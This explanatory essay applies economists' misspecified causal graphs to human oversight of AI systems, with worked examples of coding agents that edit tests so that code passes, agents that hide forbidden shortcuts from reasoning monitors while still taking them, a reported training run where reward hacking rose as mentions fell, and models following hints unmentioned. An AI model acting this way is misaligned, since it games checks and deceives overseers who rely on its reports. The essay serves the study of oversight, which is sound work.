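# Human overseers' mistaken causal models of AI systems, represented as misspecified causal graphs

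## Causal graphs and the overseer's picture of an AI system

A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. Economists use such graphs to describe people who read their data carefully but through a mistaken picture of how something works. People who oversee AI systems also rely on a simplified picture of what makes those systems go wrong. If the mistakes in that picture follow a pattern, the economists' theory might predict where an overseer will fail to look.

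For example, a programmer might review a billing function written by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own once given a task. The function should add up a member's charges and treat approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The agent's code ignores refunds instead of subtracting them, yet it passes the automatic checks that the programmer has to run before handing it over. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not reveal the fault, and asking the agent to check its own work might not either. A sensible test with a cancelled charge would also miss it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would catch it, because the balance should be zero.

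Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave this task and five others to 36 people who knew some Python, and planted silent faults of this kind in a third of the work. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which results survive. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 cases the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning an old example. Nearly all the successful fixes (26 of the 28) came from people who had tested a risk specific to the task. One participant ran the available tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement about upper and lower case, tested it, and found that the code failed.

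That difference may come from beliefs about how the code could be wrong. The experiment gives this some support, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But the two groups had only seven and six people, and nobody asked the participants what they thought might cause a fault. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

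The programmer in this example is an overseer, meaning a person charged with noticing and limiting harmful or mistaken behaviour by an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgment, a set standard or the law requires it, and the oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Monitoring can fail because the right information is missing, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misinterprets it. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs among the influences on interpretation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly says that supervising an AI agent requires an appropriate mental model of a large and mixed stream of information.

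Developers have habits that closely resemble causal beliefs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found four rules of thumb for reviewing an agent's finished work. Developers took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed outputs because they expected problems to be visible, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know themselves. It is safe to read just the plan if nothing can go wrong between the plan and the code, or just the test results if only correct code can pass.

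Either condition can fail. Coding agents infer what the user meant when the request is unclear, and they may modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out. An agent can therefore write good code for the wrong task, or pass its tests with bad code because it changed them. Guessing wrongly and editing tests are both failure mechanisms, meaning causal paths by which an AI system produces a bad outcome.

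To neglect a failure mechanism is to give it no weight, or much less weight than its real effect deserves. A skipped check is only weak evidence that an overseer has done this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about the code their agents write and the actions agents ask permission to take, such as running a command that could delete data. Such an action can do harm that leaves no trace in the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than the others did, so some of them evidently knew about the danger and let the actions through anyway.

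### Variables, arrows and missing arrows

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a request was vague or how many tests failed. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, so changing the first from outside while holding every other variable fixed may change the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, which is why the graph is formally called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

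A cause is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. An overseer can therefore simplify a graph without making it false, for example by drawing an arrow straight from vague requests to wrong code and leaving out the misreading in between.

Most of the information in a causal graph is in its missing arrows. Someone who leaves out an arrow is claiming that there is no direct effect at all, a point that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also stress in *Causal Inference*. By the usual convention, they are also claiming that no hidden variable causes two of the variables in the graph. Drawing an arrow commits a person to very little, since the effect might be tiny. Someone who drew an arrow between every pair of variables would rule out almost nothing.

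Three small patterns make up most of what follows. In a chain, one thing leads to another through a middle step:

vague request → misreading → wrong code

In this graph, vague requests are correlated with wrong code only because the agent is more likely to misread them. Once the overseer knows whether the agent misread a request, knowing whether the request was vague doesn't help predict whether the code is wrong.

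In a fork, one cause has two effects. An agent that misreads a request may write the wrong code and also write tests that look for the wrong thing:

wrong tests ← misreading → wrong code

The two effects are correlated although neither causes the other, and the correlation disappears if we look only at tasks the agent misread, or only at tasks it understood. So in both a chain and a fork, the two outer variables are correlated until we hold the middle one fixed. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains that no amount of passive observation can tell the two graphs apart. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

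A collider behaves in the opposite way. Here two causes share an effect:

correct code → tests pass ← edited tests

Suppose that the agent's code is correct in 70% of tasks, that it edits its tests at random in 20%, and that the tests pass if either is the case. (The figures are invented, and a real agent is probably more likely to edit a test that its code has failed, which would need another arrow in the graph.) Correct code and edited tests are uncorrelated across all tasks, but negatively correlated among the tasks where the tests passed. If the overseer knows only that the tests passed, the chance that the code is correct is 92%. If the overseer then learns that the agent edited the tests, the chance drops back to 70%, the same as before the tests were run. Finding one cause of an effect makes the other less likely, which psychologists call explaining away.

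All three patterns follow from one formula. The joint probability of all the variables in a graph equals the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

Call the vague request A, the misreading X and the wrong code Y. For the chain the formula becomes

P(A, X, Y) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X)

Without any graph, the laws of probability would give the same product, but with P(Y | A, X) as its last term. The graph has no arrow from A to Y, so A drops out of that term. With three yes-or-no variables, the missing arrow reduces the number of probabilities a person has to learn from seven to five.

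Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of requests are vague, and that the agent misreads 50% of vague requests and 10% of clear ones. Its code is wrong 80% of the time after a misreading and 10% of the time otherwise. By the formula, the chance that a request is vague, is misread and results in wrong code is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. The code is wrong for 45% of vague requests and 17% of clear ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. Vagueness raises the chance of a misreading by 0.4, and a misreading raises the chance of wrong code by 0.7. Multiplying these two effects along the chain gives the 28-point gap.

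### Observing and intervening

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas level. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level. In a causal graph, an intervention removes the arrows leading into the variable it sets and leaves the others in place.

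The usual notation for setting X from outside is do(X). In the chain above, an overseer who notices a misreading should suspect the request, since the chance that it was vague rises from 40% to 77%. But suppose a tester causes the misreading deliberately, by slipping the agent a false summary of the task. The misreading is now no evidence about the request, and the chance stays at 40%. In the formula, the term P(X | A) drops out:

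P(A, Y | do(X)) = P(A) × P(Y | X)

An overseer who confuses the two can draw badly wrong conclusions. If developers review the hardest tasks most carefully, carefully reviewed code will tend to contain more faults, because difficulty causes both. This correlation doesn't show that reviewing less would improve the code. Overseers constantly face this problem because their job is to act as well as watch. Whether they should halt an agent, rewrite its instructions or have it retrained depends on what would happen under do(), and a correlation in past records may be a poor guide to that.

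### When the graph is wrong

The true graph is the causal structure that produces the data, and the overseer's graph is the structure the overseer believes produces them. Fitting a graph means estimating the strength of each arrow from observed frequencies while keeping the set of arrows fixed. A person can do this without error and still end up with a false belief.

Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate this with a table of 16 observations of three yes-or-no variables. The data come from a collider, X → Y ← Z, in which X and Z are independent. Y occurs 75% of the time if X or Z is present and 25% of the time if neither is. Suppose someone fits the chain X → Y → Z to the same table. Y occurs in 75% of the rows with X and 50% of the rows without it. Z occurs in 60% of the rows with Y and 33% of the rows without it. These four figures are accurate, but combining them along the chain implies that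 bringing about X raises the chance of Z from about 47% to about 53%, when X actually has no effect on Z.

A causal graph is misspecified when it omits or misplaces part of the true structure. More data won't correct the error, because fitting the graph doesn't change its arrows. How much the error matters depends on what the person wants to know. Someone who mistakes a fork for a chain will still make correct predictions from observation, since the two are Markov equivalent, and will be wrong only about the effects of some interventions.

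An overseer can neglect a failure mechanism by leaving its arrow out of the causal graph or by giving the arrow far too little strength. Better data could correct the strength, but they can't correct the omission unless the overseer redraws the graph.

Spiegler, who brought causal graphs into economics in 2016, built a theory of decisions made by people who never revise their causal graphs. Ambuehl and colleagues note that applications of the theory are still largely theoretical because economists have only begun to test it on people. Spiegler developed it for economic choices, so applying it to AI oversight is an inference that needs its own evidence. There are four possible answers to whether the theory can predict which failure mechanisms overseers neglect.

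Overseers may hold a fixed wrong graph and fit it correctly, in which case anyone who knows both that graph and the true one can work out what they will miss. They may instead choose among competing causal stories and adopt the one that predicts the best outcome for them, so what they neglect would depend on what they hope for. Attention and learning may also explain the errors, if overseers underrate whatever they have never had reason to look at, regardless of which arrows they would draw if asked. Or overseers may hold no single coherent graph, and their judgments may shift with the question they are asked, which would leave no stable graph from which to predict their errors.

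## The case that a fixed wrong graph predicts the error

The economist Ran Spiegler set out the theory of fixed causal graphs in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016) and reviewed its uses in *Behavioral Implications of Causal Misperceptions* (2020).

The person in this theory has long-run data, meaning so many observations that chance plays no part. They fit their graph to these data and take whichever action then looks best. If P is the true distribution of the data and G is the person's graph, their belief is

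P_G(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁ in G) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ in G)

Every term on the right is an accurate frequency. The error comes from multiplying the terms together as if G had the right arrows.

Once we know a person's graph, the formula determines how their belief changes with the data, with no free parameters to adjust. Spiegler (2014), the working-paper version of the 2016 article, contrasts this with the usual way of modelling a mistaken person, which is to give them a false belief that stays the same whatever the data. We can also predict how people with different graphs will disagree about the same data.

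A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables gives correct beliefs about any data, because the formula then reduces to the ordinary laws of probability. For the same reason, adding arrows to the true graph never biases a belief, and the person finds that the extra arrows have no strength. So the errors in this theory come from arrows that people leave out or reverse.

The formula also reproduces some mistakes that economists had already explained with separate theories. For example, a naive buyer of a used car may forget that the seller knows how good the car is. As Ambuehl and colleagues explain, this buyer's graph lacks the arrow from the seller's knowledge to the price the seller will accept.

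### The Dieter's Dilemma

Spiegler's example of a dieter shows how accurate figures can add up to a false belief. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives a version with numbers. On any given day the dieter has a 50% chance of being healthy, whether or not they take a dietary supplement. The level of a chemical in their blood is abnormal only if they are ill and haven't taken the supplement. In other words, the supplement hides a symptom of the illness and does nothing about the illness itself:

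supplement → symptom ← illness

The dieter thinks that the abnormal chemical level causes the illness:

supplement → symptom → illness

A healthy day is worth 1 to the dieter, and the supplement costs k. The supplement has no effect on health, so the dieter shouldn't buy it at any price.

Suppose that the dieter takes the supplement on a quarter of days. Over 200 days, the record would look like this:

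| | Days | Healthy days | Days with a normal chemical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| No supplement | 150 | 75 | 75 |

The dieter uses this record to fit the two arrows in their graph. For the first arrow, they find that the chemical level is always normal with the supplement and normal half the time without it. For the second, they find that they were healthy on 100 of the 125 days with a normal level, or 80%, and on none of the 75 days with an abnormal level. From these figures they conclude that their chance of being healthy is 80% with the supplement and 40% without it, when it is actually 50% either way.

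The dieter mistakenly applies the 80% to every day with a normal level. On days without the supplement, a normal level means they are certainly healthy, but on days with it, a normal level is no evidence either way, and they are healthy only half the time. The dieter doesn't separate the two kinds of day because, in their graph, the supplement affects illness only through the level.

### How behaviour feeds back into belief

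The 80% figure depends on how often the dieter takes the supplement. If they take it on a fraction q of days, then

P(healthy | normal level) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

The supplement raises the chance of a normal level from 50% to 100%, so the dieter believes it raises their chance of being healthy by half of 1 / (1 + q), or 1 / (2 + 2q).

Suppose the supplement costs 0.4. A dieter who has hardly ever taken it believes in a benefit of almost 0.5 and starts buying it. As they take it more often, more of their ill days have a normal chemical level, so a normal level becomes a weaker sign of health. By the time they take it every day, the apparent benefit has fallen to 0.25, less than the supplement costs, so they cut back. At one day in four, the apparent benefit is exactly 0.4, so the dieter is indifferent between taking the supplement and skipping it and has no reason to change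 how often they take it.

Spiegler calls such a resting point a personal equilibrium. It is a pattern of action in which everything the person does with positive probability looks best to them, given the beliefs they form from the data that this same pattern produces. In the dieter's case the equilibrium is

q = (1 − 2k) / 2k

for any price between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range they take the supplement every day, and above it they never do. The formal definition also assumes that people occasionally slip and do something else, because a dieter who never missed a day would have no record of what happens without the supplement.

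The dieter's beliefs depend on how often they take the supplement, so we can't take those beliefs as given and work out the best action, as an economist normally would. Spiegler applies the same structure to a government that chooses between austerity and spending. Growth doesn't depend on the policy, and public debt is high only if the government spends and growth is low. A government that thinks debt causes low growth will make the dieter's mistake and expect austerity to raise growth.

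Feedback can reduce the loss from a wrong graph. A dieter who learned only from people who never take the supplement would believe in a benefit of 0.5, buy it every day for 0.4 and lose 0.4 a day. The dieter who learns from their own record buys it one day in four and loses an average of 0.1 a day. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, finds a similar effect among people who control for the wrong variables when estimating an action's effect. Feedback from their choices drastically reduces the loss from this error, provided that for any two types of people, one controls for all the variables the other does and possibly more.

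But feedback can also entrench a mistake. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) describes a firm that thinks only education affects its workers' productivity. Suppose education is correlated with productivity among majority workers but not among minority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the more education seems to matter in its records. If majority workers also tend to be better educated, the firm has a reason to hire even more of them.

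Some wrong graphs produce no feedback. Spiegler's condition is that each variable the person doesn't regard as a direct result of their action must be independent of the action, given whatever the person thinks causes that variable. The dieter's graph fails this test, because on days with a normal chemical level, knowing whether they took the supplement helps to predict whether they are ill. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) studies other reversed arrows, for which equilibrium effects don't matter and an ordinary calculation of the best action is enough. Ambuehl and colleagues report that Carbajal and Nachbar, in *Robust Personal Equilibrium Effects in Misspecified Causal Models* (2025), proved that when a graph fails the test, these effects arise for all the distributions the true graph allows, except a set of measure zero. So the feedback in the Dieter's Dilemma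 doesn't depend on Spiegler's choice of numbers.

### When a wrong graph gives the right answer

A dieter who had never heard of the chemical, and believed only that the supplement might affect illness, would have made no mistake. They would have compared how often they were healthy with and without the supplement, found 50% in both cases and stopped buying it. Their cruder graph leaves out the chemical, while the first graph includes it but has a wrong arrow.

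Spiegler proved a general result about when a wrong graph is harmless in this way. It assumes that the person acts before seeing the value of any other variable. The person can then trust their belief about what the action does if the action and the outcomes they care about form an ancestral clique, meaning that an arrow joins every pair of them and no variable outside the group causes any of them. The clique can be in the person's own graph or in a Markov equivalent one, which is a graph that passive observation can't tell apart from it.

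The condition works because the group has no missing arrows inside it and no arrows coming in from outside. The formula for the person's belief about these variables therefore follows from the ordinary laws of probability and gives the right answer whatever the data. If the condition fails, the belief will be wrong for some data, though not necessarily for the data the person has.

In the dieter's graph, the supplement and the symptom form an ancestral clique, and the dieter is right about how the supplement affects the symptom. They are also right about how often the symptom and the illness occur together, because the chain is Markov equivalent to a fork in which the symptom comes first. But neither the dieter's graph nor any Markov equivalent graph has an arrow between the supplement and the illness. The relationship between those two is the only one the dieter gets wrong, and they need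 to know it to decide whether to buy the supplement.

A weaker requirement is that forecasts be right on average. Suppose someone observes one variable and forecasts the others from it. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* shows that their average forecast matches the true average for every possible set of data if and only if their graph is perfect, meaning that an arrow joins any two causes of the same variable. The dieter's chain is perfect because nothing in it has two causes. The dieter is wrong about the supplement, but their forecasts of their health are still right on average. On a quarter of days they put their chance of being healthy at 80%, and on the rest at 40%, which averages to the true 50%.

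With an imperfect graph, even the average can be wrong. Suppose that a street floods only when heavy rain coincides with a blocked drain, and that each occurs on 20% of days. Because rain washes leaves into the drain, both occur together on 15% of days. A resident who thinks the two causes are unrelated will multiply 20% by 20% and expect a flood on 4% of days, but the street floods almost four times as often. The resident knows how the two causes combine to produce a flood, but their graph lacks the arrow from rain to the blocked drain.

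In Spiegler's monetary policy example, the public believes that inflation has two unrelated causes, the central bank's policy and the country's output. But policy also affects output, because unexpected inflation raises it. A central bank that understands the public's mistake can keep inflation higher on average than people expect, and so raise output repeatedly. It couldn't do this if people believed in the chain policy → inflation → output, which is also wrong but is a perfect graph.

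However, average forecasts are right whatever the graph if all the variables together follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The effects of different causes then add up, and an average of sums doesn't depend on whether the causes tend to occur together. The resident's forecast goes wrong because the flood needs both causes at once.

### How large the false effect can be

Even a perfect graph can badly distort the relationship between two variables. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019) works out the worst case. In its example, a drug company wants to show that its drug improves survival over ten years but can't wait that long. So it picks a biological marker, measures how the dose affects the marker, and combines this with older data on the marker and survival. This amounts to fitting the chain A → X → Y, where A is the dose, X the marker and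 Y survival.

Suppose that the dose and survival are actually uncorrelated. With linear regressions, the correlation that the company infers between them is the product of two true correlations:

inferred r(A, Y) = r(A, X) × r(X, Y)

The company wants the marker to correlate strongly with both dose and survival. Because dose and survival are unrelated, the squares of these two correlations can't add up to more than 1. Their product is therefore largest when each is about 0.71, which gives a false correlation of 0.5. A marker that is an equal mixture of dose and survival reaches this limit.

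Real data can come close. In figures from the World Health Organization, the correlation across countries between urban population and deaths from liver cancer among men is 0.05. With coal consumption as the middle variable, the estimated correlation rises to 0.43. The causal story is plausible, since it says that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. Eliaz and colleagues found the coal variable by searching a large database. With ten candidates for the middle variable, the false correlations were modest, and with hundreds they approached 0.5.

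Longer chains can do worse. For a chain of n variables whose two ends are uncorrelated, the largest false correlation is

(cos(90° / (n − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹

which gives the following limits:

| Variables in the chain | Largest false correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

The upper limit approaches 1 as the chain grows, whatever the true correlation. Even a short chain can reverse the sign. Under the more general version of the formula, a single middle variable can make a true correlation of −0.5 appear to be +0.25.

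These limits describe an analyst who chooses the middle variables to mislead. Most people don't choose theirs that way, so their errors should usually be smaller. For example, the dieter who takes the supplement one day in four infers a correlation of about 0.35 between the supplement and health. Still, someone who explains an outcome through a long series of plausible steps, checking each only against the next, has very little protection against a false conclusion.

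### Recovering the graph from choices

All these calculations start from the person's graph, which researchers have to identify using evidence separate from the mistake it is supposed to predict. Otherwise they could wait for a mistake and then choose a graph that explains it. This wouldn't be hard, since there are 25 possible causal graphs with three variables and 543 with four. The choice of graph would then be a free parameter, and the theory is supposed to have none.

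Ellis and Thysen show that a person's choices can supply this evidence. In their example a doctor is considering a drug for Alzheimer's disease that reduces plaque in the brain. The doctor has simulated records of 80 patients, which also list a second sign of the disease, known as tangles:

| | Patients | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No tangles, no plaque | 30 | 60% |
| No tangles, plaque | 10 | 70% |
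| Tangles, no plaque | 10 | 20% |
| Tangles, plaque | 30 | 30% |

Overall, 50% of patients without plaque are healthy, compared with 40% of those with it. A doctor who believes that plaque causes tangles will use these totals and prescribe the drug. But the share of healthy patients is 10 percentage points higher among those with plaque, both in the group with tangles and in the group without them. A doctor who believes that tangles come first, and affect both plaque and health, will compare patients within each group and conclude that the drug does harm. Since the two doctors have the same data and the same aims, we can infer from the prescription which graph each one holds.

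Ellis and Thysen turn this into a general method. An experimenter could show the doctor data in which plaque is unrelated to everything else, although patients on one treatment are clearly healthier. If the doctor is still indifferent between the treatments, every path from treatment to health in the doctor's graph must pass through plaque. Similar tests reveal the order of the variables along each path, and the whole method needs only a finite number of carefully designed datasets.

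The method recovers everything that affects the person's choices, though not every arrow. It identifies the outcome they care about, the confounders (variables they think influenced both past actions and their results), and the shortest causal paths to the outcome from the action and from those confounders. It can't distinguish a doctor who thinks plaque harms health partly by causing tangles from one who thinks plaque does all the harm directly, because the two will prescribe exactly alike as long as neither thinks the drug acts on tangles in any other way.

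Their proof assumes that the person's graph is perfect and stays the same for every dataset. It also assumes that the person cares about a single outcome, or about several that directly affect one another, and that the action they choose most often is the one they predict will work best. Ellis and Thysen say that similar methods would work for imperfect graphs but would be tedious. The experimenter must also be able to vary the data at will, which is the hardest requirement to meet in practice. Most people at work have only one history to learn from, and a few choices based on one history will be consistent with many graphs. Asking people what they think causes what may be easier, though their answers might not match the beliefs they act on.

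### Why the person never tests the graph

The theory's main assumption is that people never check their graph against the data. The dieter's own record contradicts their graph, since they were healthy on half the days with the supplement (25 of 50) and half the days without it (75 of 150). Anyone who compared these rates would see that the supplement doesn't work.

Spiegler gives two reasons why the dieter might not compare the supplement with the outcome directly. A causal model draws attention to some correlations and away from others, so someone who thinks the supplement works through the chemical will naturally look at the chemical. The necessary data may also be hard to get, in which case the chemical serves as a substitute for the outcome. In the article on forecasts, Spiegler adds that nobody can take in the relationships among many variables at once. People have to learn a few correlations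 at a time, and they use a causal story to decide which ones to learn and how to combine them.

The 2014 paper develops the point about missing data into a formal argument. Suppose the dieter has a diary that lists supplements and chemical levels, and a clinic's records that list chemical levels and illness. No record lists both supplements and illness. If the dieter fills each gap using the chemical level alone, the completed data will fit their chain exactly. Even careful study of the original records won't reveal the mistake, because they don't allow the dieter to compare supplements with illness directly. Spiegler shows that this way of filling gaps leads to the same beliefs as fitting a causal graph, provided the incomplete records overlap suitably. But it produces only perfect graphs, so it can explain the dieter's mistake but not the resident's forecast of floods, which needs another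 defence.

Other research offers further support. Ellis and Thysen cite psychologist Steven Sloman's conclusion that "causal explanations quickly become independent of the data from which they are derived". In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba studies people who do compare their model with rival models, and proves that they can keep a wrong model over the correct one even after an infinite amount of data. This is more likely when the wrong model is simple and they start with firm beliefs.

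The result about perfect graphs suggests another reason. A person who never looks at correlations may still notice if things go wrong more often than expected. The dieter won't get this warning, since they expect to be ill half the time and they are. Eliaz and colleagues similarly assume that laypeople shown a misleading analysis may be able to tell that a model is wrong about a single variable, but are much less likely to check how the variables are related.

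These defences work best when nobody has recorded actions and final outcomes together, or when the outcomes take years to appear. They are much weaker for someone who has a complete record and a good reason to study it. A dieter with a full diary could discover the mistake with a single comparison, but the theory assumes they never do.

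## What the theory predicts for someone overseeing an AI system

Someone overseeing an AI agent is in much the same position as the dieter. They can change how the agent works, watch for signs of trouble, and judge from records whether their changes help. If they interpret those records using a wrong causal graph, the theory predicts what they will conclude and how far off they will be.

Applying the theory to AI oversight is still an inference. The four examples below use invented agents and figures to show what an overseer would believe if they held a particular wrong graph and fitted it correctly. They aren't evidence that real overseers hold such graphs.

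### A reversed arrow

Suppose that a coding agent decides to take a forbidden shortcut on 20% of its tasks, for example by editing a test that its code would fail. When it does, it mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, the step-by-step text that it produces before its answer. The overseer can suppress these mentions by telling the agent not to discuss shortcuts. The agent then stops mentioning shortcuts but takes them just as often:

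suppression → mention ← shortcut

The overseer thinks that the agent talks itself into taking shortcuts:

suppression → mention → shortcut

These graphs have the same shape as the two in the Dieter's Dilemma. Over 1,000 tasks, with suppression on for half of them, this happens:

| | Tasks | Reasoning mentions a shortcut | Agent takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression on | 500 | 0 | 100 |
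| Suppression off | 500 | 100 | 100 |

The overseer has this information in two separate records. A log shows when suppression was on and what the agent wrote, and a later audit shows what the agent wrote and whether it took a shortcut. From the log, the overseer learns that the agent never mentions shortcuts with suppression on and mentions them on 20% of tasks with it off. From the audit, they learn that the agent took a shortcut on all 100 tasks with a mention and on 100 of the 900 tasks without one, or 11.1%. They combine these figures along their chain:

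- With suppression: 11.1%
- Without suppression: 20% × 100% + 80% × 11.1% = 28.9%

The overseer therefore credits suppression with cutting shortcuts by about 18 percentage points, when its true effect is zero.

They will also misjudge where to look for hidden shortcuts. They believe that 11% of the tasks without a mention contain a shortcut, whether suppression was on or off. The actual rate is 20% with suppression on and zero with it off. If the overseer spread extra checks evenly over the 900 tasks without a mention, 44% of the checks would be wasted on tasks done with suppression off.

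The overseer's mistake is larger when the warning sign is more reliable. If the agent mentioned only half of its shortcuts when suppression was off, the overseer would credit suppression with about 8 points instead of 18. Ambuehl and colleagues make the same point about the dieter, who thinks less of the supplement when the symptom predicts the disease less reliably.

As with the dieter, the overseer's belief depends on their own behaviour. If they use suppression on a fraction q of tasks, its apparent benefit is

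0.16 / (0.8 + 0.2q)

Suppose a shortcut does 1 unit of damage and suppression does 0.18 units on each task where it is used, perhaps because it makes the agent's reasoning harder to follow. An overseer who has hardly ever used suppression believes its benefit is almost 0.20 units per task, so they start using it. If they used it on every task, the apparent benefit would fall to 0.16 and they would cut back. They settle on using it for about 44% of tasks, where the apparent benefit equals the damage it does. They then lose an average of 0.08 units per task across all tasks and gain nothing.

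This feedback is weaker than it was for the dieter. The supplement's apparent benefit halved as the dieter went from never taking it to taking it every day, whereas the apparent benefit of suppression falls by only a fifth. If the agent took shortcuts on 1% of tasks, that benefit would fall by 1%. An overseer trying to prevent a rare failure therefore gets almost no correction from experience.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

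Something similar to the suppression example happened in a small training run at Google that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked for reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training by exploiting how the work is graded.

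During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

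If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 = 0.90), while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

Google's run differs from the constructed example in several ways. Suppression had no effect on how often the imaginary agent took shortcuts, whereas signs of hacking rose in Google's run. The comparison Cheng quotes is about mentions of hacking, so it doesn't show whether the penalty increased hacking or the model would have learned to hack more anyway. The penalty hid only some of the evidence, since the model was still mentioning almost two thirds of its hacks at the end. It changed the model gradually through training, whereas the imaginary overseer switches suppression on and off from task to task.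 Google's run also has no equivalent of the 44% at which the imaginary overseer settles.

The most important difference is that Google applied the penalty by accident, so nobody chose it out of a belief that mentions cause shortcuts. Its researchers then checked the model's solutions as well as its words, which the imaginary overseer never does. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run is good evidence that penalising a warning sign can remove the sign and leave the misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that any overseer holds the reversed graph.

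### A missing shared cause

Suppose that an overseer asks two AI reviewers whether a piece of code has a fault. Half of the code is faulty, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, on faulty and sound code alike. The overseer thinks that the two verdicts have only the fault in common:

first verdict ← fault → second verdict

But the reviewers are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, so they are always wrong together. The true graph has another variable, their shared blind spots, with an arrow to each verdict. The second verdict always matches the first, so when both reviewers report a fault, the chance that there is one is 80%, the same as after a single report.

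The overseer calculates as if the reviewers made their mistakes independently:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 94%

Each report of a fault multiplies the overseer's odds by four, so they go from even odds to 4 to 1 and then to 16 to 1. The error grows with further copies. The overseer would be 98.5% sure of a fault if three reviewers agreed and 99.9% sure if five did, while the true probability stays at 80%.

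This matters even if the reviewers share only some of their mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict on half the pieces of code and makes its own independent mistakes on the other half. Agreement would then justify 86% confidence, still well short of 94%.

This error is easier for the overseer to discover than the reversed arrow. Their graph implies that the reviewers will disagree on 32% of the code, but they never do. The overseer also expects 94% of the unanimous verdicts to be right, and a later audit would show that only 80% are. Either discrepancy would reveal the mistake, but the theory assumes that people don't test their graphs this way. An overseer who noticed the perfect agreement might even take it as a sign that the reviewers are good.

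### A missing direct arrow

An AI system's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. People who use this reasoning to oversee the system may wrongly assume that it includes every influence.

Suppose that half of the questions put to an AI system include a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. The hint raises the chance that the system will answer B from 10% to 70%. The system mentions the hint in its reasoning on 25% of the questions that have one, and it is equally likely to follow the hint whether it mentions it or not. The true graph has an arrow from the hint to the reasoning and another from the hint straight to the answer. The overseer leaves out the direct arrow and puts one from the reasoning to the answer instead:

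hint → mention → answer

Over 800 questions, this happens:

| | Questions | System answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, mentioned in the reasoning | 100 | 70 |
| Hint, not mentioned | 300 | 210 |
| No hint | 400 | 40 |

To fit the second arrow of the chain, the overseer compares questions with and without a mention. The system answered B on 70% of the questions with a mention. On the other 700 questions it answered B 250 times, or 35.7%. The gap is 34.3 points, and a hint raises the chance of a mention by 25%, so the overseer infers that hints raise the chance of B by

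0.25 × 34.3 = 8.6 points

The true effect is 60 points, so the overseer sees only a seventh of it. The error comes from the 210 questions where the system followed a hint without mentioning it. The overseer counts these as cases where no hint influenced the system, and so thinks the system strongly favors B.

If the system mentions a fraction m of the hints, the inferred effect is 60m / (2 − m) points:

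| Hints that the system mentions | Effect that the overseer infers |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9 points |
| 50% | 20 points |
| 75% | 36 points |
| 90% | 49 points |
| 100% | 60 points |

The overseer underestimates the effect of hints by more than the share of hints that go unmentioned. When half of the hints are mentioned, the overseer infers a third of their effect, because the unmentioned half also raises the apparent baseline.

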